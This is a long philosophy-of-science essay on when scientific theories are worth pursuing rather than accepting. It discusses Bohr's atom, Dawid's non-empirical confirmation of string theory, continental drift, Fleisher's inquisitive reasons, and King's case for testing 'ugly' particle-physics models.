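In 1993 the philosopher Peter Achinstein published a study of how Bohr defended his model of the atom, and philosophers have cited it for the idea that pursuit has weaker standards. Ernest Rutherford had proposed in 1911 that an atom consists of a small, heavy nucleus with electrons around it. According to classical electrodynamics, an orbiting electron should radiate energy continuously and spiral into the nucleus, so Rutherford's atoms should collapse. Bohr dealt with this problem in three papers published between July and November 1913, by assuming that electrons have stable orbits and jump between them.

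The hydrogen result was a striking one. The Balmer formula gives the wavelengths λ of the visible lines in hydrogen's spectrum as

1/λ = R(1/2² − 1/n²), with n = 3, 4, 5 and so on,

where R is a constant that physicists knew only from measurement. In Bohr's model, the energy of an electron in the nth orbit is −2π²me⁴/(h²n²), where m and e are the electron's mass and charge and h is Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. When an electron falls from orbit n to orbit k, the light carries away the difference in energy. Its frequency is therefore

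(2π²me⁴/h³) × (1/k² − 1/n²).

With k = 2, this has the same form as the Balmer formula. Bohr could also calculate the factor in front, and got about 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second. The measured value was 3.29 × 10¹⁵, and the difference was within the uncertainty in the electron's charge and the other constants. With k = 3, the expression gave an infrared series that Friedrich Paschen had already observed. Other values of k gave series that nobody had yet seen. So even if Bohr used the Balmer formula to construct his model, the model also gave results that he had not built into it.

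Bohr claimed little for the model in his letters. In February 1913, five months before the first paper appeared, he told George de Hevesy that his hopes rested on the general "point of view" he had reached, not on any result he could obtain with his own "poor means". Achinstein concludes that Bohr was recommending that other physicists work on the model, not that they believe it.

Achinstein used the case to criticize a simple standard for pursuit, which he attributed to Peirce. By that standard, a theory is reasonable to pursue if it would explain some observed phenomena if true, satisfies general criteria such as simplicity, and can be investigated with reasonable resources. Achinstein thought this too permissive, because a great many theories would explain something if true. If there is no reason to think that a theory gives the correct explanation, he argued, it may not be interesting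 enough to pursue, especially when there are more promising ones. He also thought the standard left out Bohr's aim of finding an explanation of spectral lines that followed from a theory of atomic structure.

Achinstein's own standard starts from the scientist's questions and from what he calls instructions, which are constraints on a satisfactory answer. An instruction might be that the answer must agree with certain observations, or that scientists must be able to afford to test it. A scientist can reasonably pursue a theory if they are justified in asking those questions, imposing those constraints, and believing that the theory answers the questions within the constraints.

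Fischer cites Achinstein's study as an example of the tendency to treat the criteria for pursuit as weaker than those for acceptance. Achinstein's criteria are weaker in one way, since a scientist can meet them without believing that the theory is probable. Achinstein even allows that it may be reasonable to pursue a theory with no independent support and no known way of testing it, if it is the only one that answers an important question. But this makes it uncertain whether he supports the plausibility view, because his main requirement is that a theory should answer the right questions in the right way, which is different from having a small amount of evidence for its truth.

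The hydrogen result could have been a reason for pursuit on either view, because it made Bohr's model more probable and also showed that a theory of atomic structure could yield the spectral lines. Defenders of the plausibility view can also explain why Bohr worked on a model he did not think probable. Nyrup suggests treating the hypothesis under investigation as the looser idea that electrons are arranged roughly as the model represents them. Bohr could have thought this plausible while expecting the details to be wrong. Physicists did revise the model repeatedly as they discovered anomalies, and they regarded being able to account for the anomalies in this way as a major success. Ghins (2012), in *Bohr's Modelling of the Atom*, remarks that philosophers and historians like to use Bohr's papers flexibly to support views they already hold. The episode is good evidence that scientists pursue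 theories without thinking them probable in their current form, but it does not show which kind of reason led them to do so.

### Kitcher's lone truth-seeker

Lowering the threshold for pursuit only partly solves the problem of innovation. If pursuit required the same kind of support as acceptance, but less of it, an established theory would also meet the lower standard, and by a wider margin than its new rival. A scientist would be allowed to work on the new theory but would never have a reason to prefer it. Fischer concludes that a solution needs criteria by which a theory that is not yet acceptable can do better than one that is.

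In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that if a scientist working alone should accept the better-supported theory in order to have true beliefs, the same aim seems to require pursuing that theory too, since working on a theory that is probably false "is likely to breed more falsehood". He thought it could be rational to work on the weaker theory only in a community where others are working on the stronger one. In his view, scientists who do so are either sacrificing their own prospects of finding the truth for the benefit of the group or looking for something else, such as fame.

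Nyrup replies that pursuing a false theory need not produce false beliefs, because one way to pursue a theory is to test it. If the theory is false and the test is reliable, the scientist will probably learn that the theory is false, and so gain a true belief. For example, if scientists test 2,000 theories, of which 100 are true, and the test gives the right verdict 95 per cent of the time, they can expect to identify about 1,805 of the 1,900 false theories as false.

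| | True theories | False theories |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 95 | 95 |
| Fail the test | 5 | 1,805 |

The scientists judge 1,900 of the 2,000 theories correctly, although nearly all the theories are false. This is a good reply to Kitcher's argument as he stated it. But only half of the theories that passed are true, so a scientist who believed every theory that passed one test would acquire many false beliefs. People who work on improbable theories can avoid this by retesting the successful ones before accepting them.

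Developing a false theory can also lead to true beliefs. Scientists may find out exactly where it goes wrong, or discover that it gets something right that the best-supported theory leaves out. Nyrup also appeals to McMullin's point that a well-established theory may have little left to offer. Even if each project within the established theory is more likely to succeed, a new theory may suggest so many more projects that it leads to more discoveries overall. Some of these discoveries would be valuable even if the theory's predictions failed. Alan Musgrave's example is Antoine Lavoisier's prediction that chemists could extract oxygen from every acid. The prediction was wrong, but in finding this out chemists discovered that hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen.

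Kitcher's worry is more convincing when scientists use a theory to solve some other problem. Nyrup concedes that relying on the experimental procedures of a poorly supported theory may well lead to false results. A chemist who tests a new theory of solutions can learn something whether or not it is correct, but one who assumes the theory when calculating the weight of a molecule may get the weight wrong. So the amount of support a theory needs depends partly on what scientists intend to do with it. Using a theory to solve another problem comes close to accepting it, and so requires similar evidence.

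### String theory and the search for alternatives

Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, argues that some considerations that seem only to be reasons to pursue a theory are in fact evidence for it, and so also support accepting it. His main example is string theory, which replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings. Many physicists hope that it will unify gravity with the three other fundamental forces.

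String theory has no direct empirical success of the kind Bohr's model had. Testing it directly would require energies far beyond those of any existing particle accelerator. The theory also requires ten dimensions, most of them curled up too small to observe, and it has something like 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, corresponding to different ways of curling them up. Nobody knows which solution, if any, describes our universe. Even so, string theory has been prominent in fundamental physics for decades, and many who work on it trust it.

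Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, defends this trust with evidence that the theory itself could not predict. He calls a theory viable within some range of experiments, such as all those up to a certain energy, if its predictions agree with all the data that anyone could collect there. He prefers viability to truth because some very successful theories in physics are not, strictly speaking, true. His best-known argument is the no-alternatives argument, which runs as follows:

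1. Physicists have searched hard, and for a long time, for another theory that solves the same problem, and have not found one.
2. This failure is more likely if few satisfactory alternatives exist than if many do.
3. The failure therefore raises the probability that few exist.
4. The fewer alternatives there are, the more likely it is that the theory physicists have already found is the viable one.
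5. The failure therefore raises the probability that this theory is viable.

Some invented numbers show how much this might matter. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the theory has few alternatives. If it has few, it has an 80 per cent chance of being viable, and if it has many, a 10 per cent chance. Its overall chance of being viable is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24 per cent. Suppose also that physicists would fail to find an alternative 90 per cent of the time if there were few and 30 per cent of the time if there were many, and that their failure is evidence about the theory's viability only because it is evidence about the number of alternatives. If they fail, the chance that there are few alternatives rises from 20 to about 43 per cent, and the chance that the theory is viable rises from 24 to 40 per cent.

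Dawid acknowledges another possible explanation of the failure, which is that alternatives exist but physicists haven't been clever or diligent enough to find them. If the problem is so hard that physicists would fail 85 per cent of the time even with many alternatives to find, their failure raises the chance that the theory is viable only from 24 to about 25 per cent. The argument still counts as confirmation in the Bayesian sense, in which any increase in probability is enough, but the increase is too small to matter.

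Dawid therefore combines the argument with two others. The meta-inductive argument is based on the record of similar theories. If earlier theories in the field also seemed to have no alternatives, and experiments later supported them, that is evidence that physicists are good at judging when alternatives are scarce. Dawid's strongest example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their masses. Physicists trusted it almost unanimously before they discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. The argument from unexpected explanatory connections applies when a theory solves problems that nobody designed it to solve. Physicists first developed string theory in the late 1960s to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together. It failed at that, but they found that it implies that there is a graviton, a hypothetical particle that carries gravity. Dawid argues that a theory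 is more likely to solve extra problems if few possible theories could solve them all.

He does not claim that these arguments can establish string theory, and he says they have never conclusively confirmed a theory in any science. How much the arguments add depends largely on the historical record, and the Higgs mechanism is only one case. A fair assessment would also count the theories that physicists trusted on similar grounds but that later failed.

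The physicist Carlo Rovelli, one of the argument's critics, says in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that string theory does have alternatives. He works on one of them, loop quantum gravity, which attempts to combine quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravitation. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* quotes his remark that people who embrace loop quantum gravity also consider it "the only game in town", given their own assumptions. Dawid answers that loop quantum gravity is not a real alternative, since only string theory attempts to unify all the forces. Both may be right, because whether there are alternatives depends on which problem a theory has to solve. But then the argument will do little to persuade physicists who do not think the forces need to be unified.

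Other critics have focused on a formal proof, published by Dawid and two colleagues in 2015, that failing to find alternatives can confirm a theory. *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument* objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists, since it could not convince anyone who did not already believe in non-empirical confirmation. *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) argues that the proof cannot have the central role Dawid intended for it, because the confirmation it establishes need not be significant. In the invented example, a rise from 24 to 25 per cent would satisfy the proof as well as a rise to 40 per cent.

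### Reasons to believe or reasons to pursue

*String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* (Cabrera 2021) argues that much of this dispute comes from confusing pursuit with belief. When Dawid writes that physicists have a high degree of trust in string theory, he could mean that they think it is probably right or that they think it is well worth working on. Cabrera thinks it would be uncharitable to attribute the first view to most string theorists, who readily admit that the theory is incomplete. But Joseph Polchinski, a prominent string theorist, put the probability that the theory is correct at 98.5 per cent, which Rovelli cites as an example of relying too much on non-empirical arguments. Cabrera replies that Polchinski himself called such calculations "statistical games" and said they were not the point.

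Cabrera grants that the failure to find alternatives can raise a theory's probability, but thinks that Dawid's three arguments are better reasons to pursue a theory than to believe it. If string theory is the only available way to unify the forces, and there is no strong reason to think they can't be unified, then it makes sense to keep working on it. It still makes sense if there are one or two rivals with no better support, so loop quantum gravity weakens the argument for pursuit much less than the argument for belief. The resemblance to earlier successful theories becomes an argument by analogy, which scientists often use to recommend a hypothesis for further work. The unexpected connections matter because scientists want theories that explain a great deal.

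This last point is also an argument against the single scale. A theory that covers more ground makes more claims, and each extra claim is another way for it to be wrong. Cabrera's example is Newton's theory of gravity, which on the usual simplified account implies both Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Anything that makes Newton's theory true then makes those laws true as well, so

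P(Newton's theory) ≤ P(Galileo's law and Kepler's laws).

Scientists nevertheless prefer Newton's theory, partly because it covers much more. If breadth is a reason to work on a theory, that cannot be because broader theories are more probable.

Cabrera also considers the reply that a theory deserves work only if its probability exceeds some modest threshold. He objects that scientists often work on theories and models they know to be false. For instance, a model of how the ocean absorbs heat may treat the ocean as infinitely deep. This objection is strong if the threshold concerns truth, but weaker if it concerns viability in Dawid's sense, because such a model may still give correct predictions over a certain range. Cabrera's stronger objection is that pursuit also depends on costs, ethics and practical feasibility, which have nothing to do with whether a theory is true. Someone who favours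 a single scale could reply that these considerations only determine how much evidence is enough, but this would concede that evidence alone does not determine whether a theory is worth pursuing.

Dawid has rejected the reading that Cabrera recommends. At a workshop in Munich in 2015, he said that his arguments were reasons to believe string theory, not only to pursue it. In the journal Inference, he wrote that such reasons may lead scientists to believe that an untested theory is "probably viable". In his 2017 paper he admits that physicists can have purely strategic reasons for working on a theory, for example that it is the easiest to develop. But he argues that these reasons often conflict and are convincing only if the alternatives are about equally promising, so a strong commitment to one theory requires some reason to trust it. He adds that people looking for a cure for a disease may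 care about a hypothesis only as a means to the cure, whereas people do fundamental physics in order to know about the world. Learning that a theory is probably viable is therefore valuable in itself, especially if conclusive tests are more than a generation away.

Dawid is right that a theory's probability can be worth knowing even when nobody has to decide what to work on, but this doesn't show that decisions about pursuit require a high probability. In the invented example, a physicist who thinks string theory has a 25 per cent chance of being viable and one who thinks it has a 40 per cent chance could both sensibly work on it, particularly if neither knows of a better option. Dawid allows that a scientist without stronger arguments may be justified in following a sense of elegance when choosing a research direction, although he denies that elegance gives other people a reason to trust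 the theory. Like Cabrera, Duerr and Fischer do not regard judgements of pursuit-worthiness as a form of confirmation. The failure to find alternatives can still be both evidence for a theory and a reason to pursue it, but its strength as a reason for pursuit should not be taken as a measure of its strength as evidence.

In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, Dawid (2020) responds to another criticism, that supporters of almost any theory could use arguments like his. He maintains that the arguments do discriminate between theories. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid apply them to modified Newtonian dynamics, which Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983. This theory explains the unexpectedly fast rotation of the outer parts of galaxies without dark matter, the unseen matter that most cosmologists think is responsible. They conclude that the no-alternatives argument for the theory relies on conditions that have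 no bearing on whether it is correct, and that the argument from unexpected explanatory success fails because there is a known alternative.

Another concern is that string theorists will use Dawid's arguments to defend their dominance of the field. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) names David Gross as a physicist who might find them attractive for this purpose. Dawid replies that if such arguments are significant, that is a reason to pursue alternative research programmes rather than suppress them. A good reason to agree with him is that the failure to find an alternative is evidence for string theory only if capable people have looked for one. Physicists who rely on the argument therefore have a reason to want some colleagues to keep looking.

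## The view that pursuit has standards of its own

Physicists who look for an alternative to string theory often work on ideas that have even less support than string theory. A lower threshold of evidence for pursuit would allow this work but give no reason to prefer it, since string theory would meet the threshold more easily. King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, makes the same point about new models in general and concludes that pursuit has its own standards, by which a new theory can do better than an old one.

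The argument depends on the assumption that scientists should work on whichever theory scores highest, and a defender of the lower threshold can deny this. Suppose that theories are scored out of 100 for their present support, and that acceptance requires 90 and pursuit requires 20. An established theory with 95 and a new one with 25 both qualify for pursuit. A scientist could then choose the new theory because few people are working on it, or because the next experiment is cheap, and the choice would not be irrational. But neither reason is evidence that the theory is true, so the defender can answer the argument only by accepting that some reasons for pursuing a theory are not evidence for it.

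The argument also doesn't show that pursuit requires a different list of virtues. Laudan measures problem-solving for both acceptance and pursuit, but for pursuit he considers how fast it is growing, and a new theory can be growing faster than its rivals even if its total is lower. A scientist could likewise keep the ordinary standards and ask how well each theory will meet them in ten years. So the argument rules out ranking theories for pursuit by the support they have now. The standards for pursuit might still be the ordinary ones, applied to what a theory may become, or they might involve considerations that are irrelevant to acceptance.

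### Untested fertility and the use of analogies

McMullin defined a theory's proven fertility as its record of coping with anomalies and opening up new areas, which he thought was evidence of truth. A theory's untested fertility depends on how likely it is to lead to interesting extensions, solve outstanding problems or bring separate fields together. Kuhn called fertility "fruitfulness", and Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, points out that Kuhn's definition could refer to either a theory's record or its prospects.

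An early success can add to both a theory's proven fertility and its untested fertility. Bohr's hydrogen formula added to his model's proven fertility by yielding the spectral lines already measured. It added to the model's untested fertility by implying series that nobody had seen and by raising the question of whether similar calculations would work for other atoms. A result that settled one question and raised no others would have been equally good evidence, but it would have given physicists less reason to keep working on the model.

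Fischer complains that McMullin does not explain what untested fertility is or how anyone could detect it. Whitt explains more with her formal indices, features a theory already has that show scientists what to do next. One is a good analogy, which maps relations from a familiar domain onto the domain under study. Her example is Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system. The sun is far heavier than the planets, and its distance from them is large compared with their size, so by analogy Rutherford could predict light electrons revolving at a great distance around a heavy nucleus.

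| Mark | What it requires | In Rutherford's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Scientists understand the familiar domain well | Physicists knew in detail how planets move |
| Validity | The theory of the familiar domain is well established | Newton's theory of gravitation had long been well established |
| Clarity | The mapping between the domains is exact | The nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets |
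| Open-endedness | Parts of the similarity are still unknown | Physicists still had to work out many quantities in the atomic model |

An analogy's open-endedness shows why it is more than weak evidence. Once scientists have worked out every part of the comparison, it suggests no further work, and on Whitt's account it stops being a sign of promise, whereas evidence still counts after its implications have been worked out. Rutherford's analogy was also useful where it broke down. Electrons should have spiralled into the nucleus, but planets do not spiral into the sun, and Bohr took up the problem this difference raised. Nyrup adds that an analogy can let scientists transfer a way of building models to a new subject, as when physicists treated the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid.

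Whitt's other formal index is an experimental strategy, meaning a set of extra assumptions and procedures that make a theory testable. Dalton needed one because chemists cannot work out atomic weights from combining weights without knowing how many atoms of each element a compound contains. He assumed that compounds are as simple as possible, and so took water to contain one atom of hydrogen for each atom of oxygen. By modern measurements, the oxygen in water weighs about eight times as much as the hydrogen, so his assumption would make an oxygen atom about eight times as heavy as a hydrogen atom, when it is really about sixteen times as heavy. Although the assumption was wrong about water, it let chemists calculate definite quantities, which they could later correct.

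Whitt thinks that a strategy is more promising if more varied evidence supports it, and that a powerful new instrument or procedure adds to a theory's promise. Ordinary evidence still matters on her account, but as support for the assumptions that scientists use to test the theory. Fischer objects that she does not explain what makes an instrument powerful or an assumption fruitful. But a chemist or physicist could often recognize a workable strategy before the theory had produced any results, when neither Laudan's rule nor a record of correct predictions could be used to judge it.

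### Potential coherence and continental drift

Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer took a different approach in 2014. They kept the ordinary standards but applied them to what a theory could become. As Fischer explains, they started from the philosopher Laurence BonJour's view that beliefs are justified by how well they cohere. Coherent beliefs are consistent, have many inferences connecting them (BonJour's "inferential density"), and explain a lot. For Šešelja and Straßer, a theory's actual coherence matters for acceptance, and its potential coherence matters for pursuit. They compare a young theory to a painter's first sketch of a landscape, which cannot compete with finished paintings but may already show that it could become as realistic.

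They also require a programmatic character, meaning that the theory has concepts and methods that let scientists keep working despite its problems and towards solving them. This affects how scientists should treat anomalies, as Šešelja and Straßer describe in their paper on Kuhn. Scientists deciding whether to accept a theory need to consider what it fails to explain as well as what it explains, but when deciding whether to pursue it, they are more interested in whether the failures leave anything useful to do.

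Šešelja and Erik Weber used these criteria to argue that Wegener's theory of continental drift was worth pursuing in the early twentieth century. Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single land mass and then drifted apart through the ocean floor. This could explain why different continents had similar fossils, and why rock structures were similar along matching coastlines. Because all these explanations came from a single claim, the theory's internal inferential density was potentially high. The theory also had many potential connections with neighbouring sciences, including seismology.

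Few geologists at the time were so favourable. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* calls the profession's reaction "militantly hostile" and notes that most geologists had simply ignored a similar theory that Frank Taylor published in 1910. Fano and Macchia observe in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* that a little more than half a century ago, drift was still a working hypothesis that only a few scientists thought worth attention. On the potential-coherence account, these geologists could have been right not to accept drift but wrong to ignore it. Wegener had no good explanation of what could push continents through solid rock, but this was also a problem to work on. In the late 1920s, the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow convection currents below the crust might move the continents.

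It is easier to recognize a theory's potential after the theory has been developed. Fano and Macchia also note that plate tectonics, the theory geologists now accept, is quite different from Wegener's original theory. A theory whose future is still open would be a fairer test of the account, and Fischer offers one from particle physics. Many physicists have believed in a principle called naturalness, which says that a theory should not depend on extremely precise cancellations between unrelated quantities. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, seems to violate this principle. If it remains valid up to the highest energies at which physicists think it might, the small mass of the Higgs boson requires quantities to cancel to about thirty orders of magnitude. According to supersymmetry, each known particle has an undiscovered partner, and the partners' effects could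 make most of this fine adjustment unnecessary.

Naturalness and supersymmetry therefore have high potential coherence. They are consistent, naturalness suggests supersymmetry, and supersymmetry could explain why the Standard Model appears unnatural. Supporters saw this as a further reason to work on supersymmetry. Critics saw a doubtful principle and an unconfirmed theory supporting each other, and experiments have repeatedly failed to find the predicted particles. Fischer concludes that coherence alone can't settle which side is right. Drift looks different in one respect, because geologists had gathered the fossil and rock evidence without relying on the theory. Šešelja and Straßer could require connections to independently gathered evidence like this, but that would give ordinary evidence a larger role in their account.

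Fischer also suspects that their criteria conflict. The more closely the parts of a theory depend on each other, the harder it is to revise one part without disturbing the rest, so high inferential density may leave less room for development. Programmatic character has no counterpart in BonJour's theory, so it is unclear whether this criterion is part of a theory's justification or merely convenient for the people working on the theory.

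### Reasons that promote inquiry

In *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, Fleisher (2022) argues that such considerations can be epistemic reasons (reasons connected with the aims of knowledge) without being evidence. A fact is evidence for a theory if it makes the theory more probable. An inquisitive reason favours doing something because doing it is likely to make inquiry succeed. Fleisher calls an inquisitive reason a promise reason when it is a feature of a theory, such as a useful analogy.

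Testability, for example, can make a theory worth pursuing without making it much more probable. Most theories that scientists can test are false, but testing one produces new evidence whatever the result. In the example used against Kitcher, only 100 of 2,000 theories were true and the test was right 95 per cent of the time, so most of the test's correct results were rejections of false theories.

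This argument has a limit, because a test that is likely to give a correct verdict may still be unlikely to teach scientists anything important. In the same example, the scientists already thought that any one of these theories was probably false, and a negative result would only lower its probability from 5 to about 0.3 per cent. A positive result would raise it to 50 per cent, but they should expect one less than 10 per cent of the time. Testability is a stronger reason for pursuit when the result could change what scientists do next, or when they cannot already guess it.

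A theory's first correct prediction is evidence for the theory. It also shows that scientists can derive predictions from the theory and check them, as a first failed prediction would. So part of the encouragement that scientists take from an early success may come from having found a way to test the theory, which they would also have learned from a clear failure.

An anomaly can be evidence against a theory and also a reason to work on it. Edward Morley kept looking for the ether after he and Albert Michelson failed to detect it in their 1887 experiment. He did not find it, but his work led to large improvements in experimental design that were useful for other purposes. Fleisher admits that calling a theory promising because of its anomalies stretches the ordinary meaning of the word.

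Not everything that helps research should count as an epistemic reason to pursue a theory. Fleisher imagines a scientist who works better when she eats sandwiches and must choose between two laboratories that are testing equally viable theories. One laboratory is closer to a sandwich shop. Fleisher thinks this reason is too weak to consider, because considering every such reason would make deciding impossible and considering only this one would distort the result. Fischer replies that a stronger practical reason, such as whether a remote site has any food at all, would then count as epistemic. He suggests separating the merits of a theory from those of the place where people work on it, since the theory would be just as interesting if the sandwich shop closed. Early success would then count among the merits of the theory, because a correct prediction is a fact about the theory that every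 laboratory can take into account.

### Theoretical virtues as prospects and as savings

Duerr and Fischer combine many of these ideas in their virtue-economic account of pursuit-worthiness. They compare an idea's expected benefits with the mental effort of working on it, and use theoretical virtues as signs of both. Their list of virtues follows Kuhn's and includes accuracy, consistency, simplicity, fertility, explanatory power, the power to unify different phenomena, and coherence within the theory and with other knowledge.

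Many philosophers also use such virtues to judge whether to accept a theory, so Duerr and Fischer need to explain how pursuit differs. Acceptance depends on the virtues a theory has already shown, whereas pursuit can depend on virtues it is only likely to acquire. Philosophers also apply the list for acceptance strictly. It contains little beyond consistency, accuracy and fit with other knowledge, and whether simplicity or fertility belongs on it is controversial. Scientists deciding what to pursue can use a longer list and apply it more forgivingly, looking for a young theory's strengths instead of focusing on every weakness.

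Duerr and Fischer think the most important difference between acceptance and pursuit is probably one of priorities. Scientists deciding whether to accept a theory look for virtues that indicate that it is true or fits the facts, while those deciding whether to pursue it look for virtues that help them extend and improve knowledge, such as fertility and testability. A scientist can prefer a simple theory for this purpose without believing that the world is simple. For instance, physicists in many areas study a model called φ⁴ theory because its mathematics is simple enough to work with.

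Some virtues save effort in other ways. A theory that coheres with established science lets researchers borrow results instead of producing them all themselves. The modern synthesis in evolutionary biology did this by bringing together genetics, zoology and palaeontology. Newtonian astronomy had a powerful heuristic, a guide to what to do next when the planets did not move quite as calculated. Astronomers could refine their model of the solar system step by step without inventing a new approach each time.

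On this account, pursuing a theory requires less evidence than accepting it, but is more demanding in other respects. A formula that fits all the data but connects with nothing else and raises no new questions might be acceptable, yet there would be little reason to keep working on it. Conversely, the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of magnetism, is well worth exploring even though physicists know that it misrepresents real magnets. Duerr and Fischer think this example also favours their account over potential coherence, because such a model is unlikely ever to become acceptable.

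The virtues still have to be weighed, and competent people may weigh them differently. Einstein and Bohr agreed that quantum mechanics predicted accurately, but Einstein thought it lacked internal coherence and clashed with the rest of physics, and Bohr disagreed. To keep the weights from being arbitrary, Duerr and Fischer ask each evaluator to adjust them against a set of theories that the evaluator regards as outstanding achievements and against the evaluator's wider view of what science should be like. The evaluator revises all three until they fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. Duerr and Fischer expect that most scientists would choose similar achievements, such as relativity and the modern synthesis, and so would arrive at similar weights.

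This procedure should make an evaluator's judgements consistent, but it is less clear that it would make them reliable, because the weights are fitted only to achievements that succeeded and not to theories that once seemed to have the same virtues but failed. Duerr and Fischer say that empirical virtues usually get strong weights, so early success matters a good deal on their account. But a scientist who follows it can still prefer a theory with no confirmed predictions to one with several, if its other prospects are good enough.

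### Why Copernicus's problems attracted astronomers

Lichtenstein uses the history of astronomy to argue that when scientists seem to disagree about how good a theory is, they often agree on its merits but disagree about what to do next. Ptolemaic astronomers used the equant, a point away from the centre of a planet's circle about which the planet's motion is uniform. Copernicus disliked equants, and many astronomers admired his techniques for avoiding them. But Tycho Brahe and a group of astronomers at Wittenberg tried to use those techniques in Earth-centred systems. The French astronomer Jean-Baptiste Morin later did something similar with Johannes Kepler's elliptical orbits.

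Most astronomers also agreed that the main weakness of Copernicus's theory was that it contradicted accepted physics. Aristotelians explained the fall of a stone by its tendency to move towards the centre of the universe, and this explanation failed if the Earth was not there. Some astronomers took this conflict as a reason to keep the Earth still, while others took it as a problem to work on. Copernicus suggested that heaviness is a tendency of parts to come together into a globe, and Kepler developed a related idea. Galileo worked on a theory of motion compatible with a moving Earth. Lichtenstein concludes that scientists can find a theory attractive because of its explanatory weaknesses.

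He limits this claim to weaknesses in otherwise promising approaches, since scientists do not pursue theories they think have no explanatory value. Even so, a weakness can't explain why someone chose one theory over the other, because both had weaknesses and both kept astronomers busy. A scientist can start work on a theory at its weakness, but the decision to take up the theory depends on whether the problem looks solvable and what else the theory offers.

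Lichtenstein considers the objection that people chose between Ptolemy's system and Copernicus's according to which claims they believed. Someone confident that Mars goes around the Earth would be more inclined to work on Ptolemy's system. He accepts that such beliefs affect judgements of pursuit-worthiness, but says that other considerations do too. Another objection is that astronomers turned to Copernicus because Ptolemy's system had failed. Lichtenstein replies that "failed" can mean that a theory has not worked so far or that, like a failed business, it can't go on. A poor record is evidence that the theory can't go on, but a scientist deciding what to work on needs to know how far to trust that evidence. The same is true of a good record, so an early success can matter for pursuit without being what scientists ultimately want to know.

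### The fifth force after its refutation

Physicists sometimes continue testing a hypothesis after rejecting it. In the 1980s they considered whether there might be a fifth force of nature, in addition to gravity, electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Nyrup, following Allan Franklin's history of the episode, describes it as a force about 1 per cent as strong as gravity with a range of around 100 metres. Physicists usually write a correction of this kind as

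V(r) = −(Gm₁m₂/r) × (1 + αe^(−r/λ)),

where V is the potential energy of two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, and G is Newton's gravitational constant. The size of α gives the strength of the new force relative to gravity, and λ gives its range. If α is 0.01 and λ is 100 metres, the correction at 100 metres is about 0.37 per cent. At a kilometre it is less than a ten-thousandth of 1 per cent, so precise observations of the planets would not reveal it.

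Experimenters tested the hypothesis extensively in the late 1980s, and by the end of 1990 physicists regarded it as conclusively refuted. Some of them continued the experiments anyway. According to Franklin, they wanted to know how strongly the evidence counted against any departure from Newton's law at short distances, although they no longer thought the original hypothesis had a chance. They had excluded the original values of α and λ in the formula, and more precise measurements could exclude others. Because the apparatus already existed, this was a relatively cheap way to learn more.

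Someone who thinks that pursuit always requires plausibility could reply that the experimenters were no longer pursuing the fifth force, but other hypotheses that might still have been true. Nyrup grants that this may be right, but answers that the physicists seem to have thought these hypotheses plausible only in the sense that earlier experiments had not excluded them. Countless ideas that nobody works on would meet this very weak requirement. These hypotheses were different because physicists had a good way to test them. The episode therefore supports Fleisher's view of testability more clearly than it supports the idea that a refuted theory can itself remain worth pursuing.

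### Particle physics after the Higgs boson

King also uses examples of physicists working with equipment they already have. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) but have found no particles beyond the Standard Model there, and the LHC's proposed successor might not collide protons at higher energies until the mid-2070s. King argues that in this situation physicists have good reason to work on "ugly" models, which are ad hoc, complicated, narrow in scope or hard to reconcile with other knowledge.

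Some physicists use supersymmetry to explain dark matter. When experiments failed to find the particles predicted by the simplest supersymmetric model, physicists moved to a more complicated one with additional particles and adjustable quantities. In 2018, researchers searched 25 million combinations of values for these quantities and found only 2,500 that were still possible, or one in 10,000. King thinks the model is still worth testing because physicists can test it with existing equipment and finding a dark matter particle would be an enormous discovery.

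King's other models have different faults:

- **The relaxion.** In 2015, physicists proposed a field that changed slowly in the early universe and settled at a point that made the Higgs boson light. The simplest version requires the universe to have grown by a factor of e (about 2.7) some 10³³ times during its early rapid expansion, when most cosmological models need only 50 or 60. But it offered a new approach to the naturalness problem, and many physicists worked on variants that might avoid this difficulty.
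- **Repulsive gravity.** Some physicists proposed that matter and antimatter repel each other, which might explain why the expansion of the universe is speeding up. This contradicts general relativity, and few expected it to be right. CERN was already producing antimatter, however, so experimenters could trap some antihydrogen, release it and count how much escaped through the top and the bottom. Ordinary gravity implied that about 80 per cent would leave through the bottom. In 2023, the experimenters reported that antimatter falls much as matter does, and put the probability that their data were consistent with repulsive gravity at less than 10⁻¹⁵.
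- **Models of lepton flavour universality violation.** The Standard Model treats electrons and their heavier relatives, such as muons, alike except for their masses. In 2015, measurements at the LHC differed from this prediction by 2.6 standard deviations, and in 2021 by about 3, short of the 5 that particle physicists require for a discovery. Theorists proposed models that explained this anomaly and little else, some of which conflicted with other data. Later analyses agreed with the Standard Model.

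The last case shows that slight empirical encouragement can lead to a great deal of work. The models fitted a possible anomaly, but theorists had built them to do so, and this was a much weaker success than Bohr's. King still considers the work reasonable because the models were easy to test and a real violation would have revealed a flaw in the Standard Model.

King concludes from these cases that a model that offers a possible solution to an existing problem can be worth pursuing if it is easy to test soon, with equipment that exists or is cheap to adapt, or if it takes a radically new approach. Most of these models would do badly by Laudan's rule, because they address one problem and often create others. Even broad scope, which once made supersymmetry attractive, is no longer much of an advantage, since models that solve many problems at once are harder to test.

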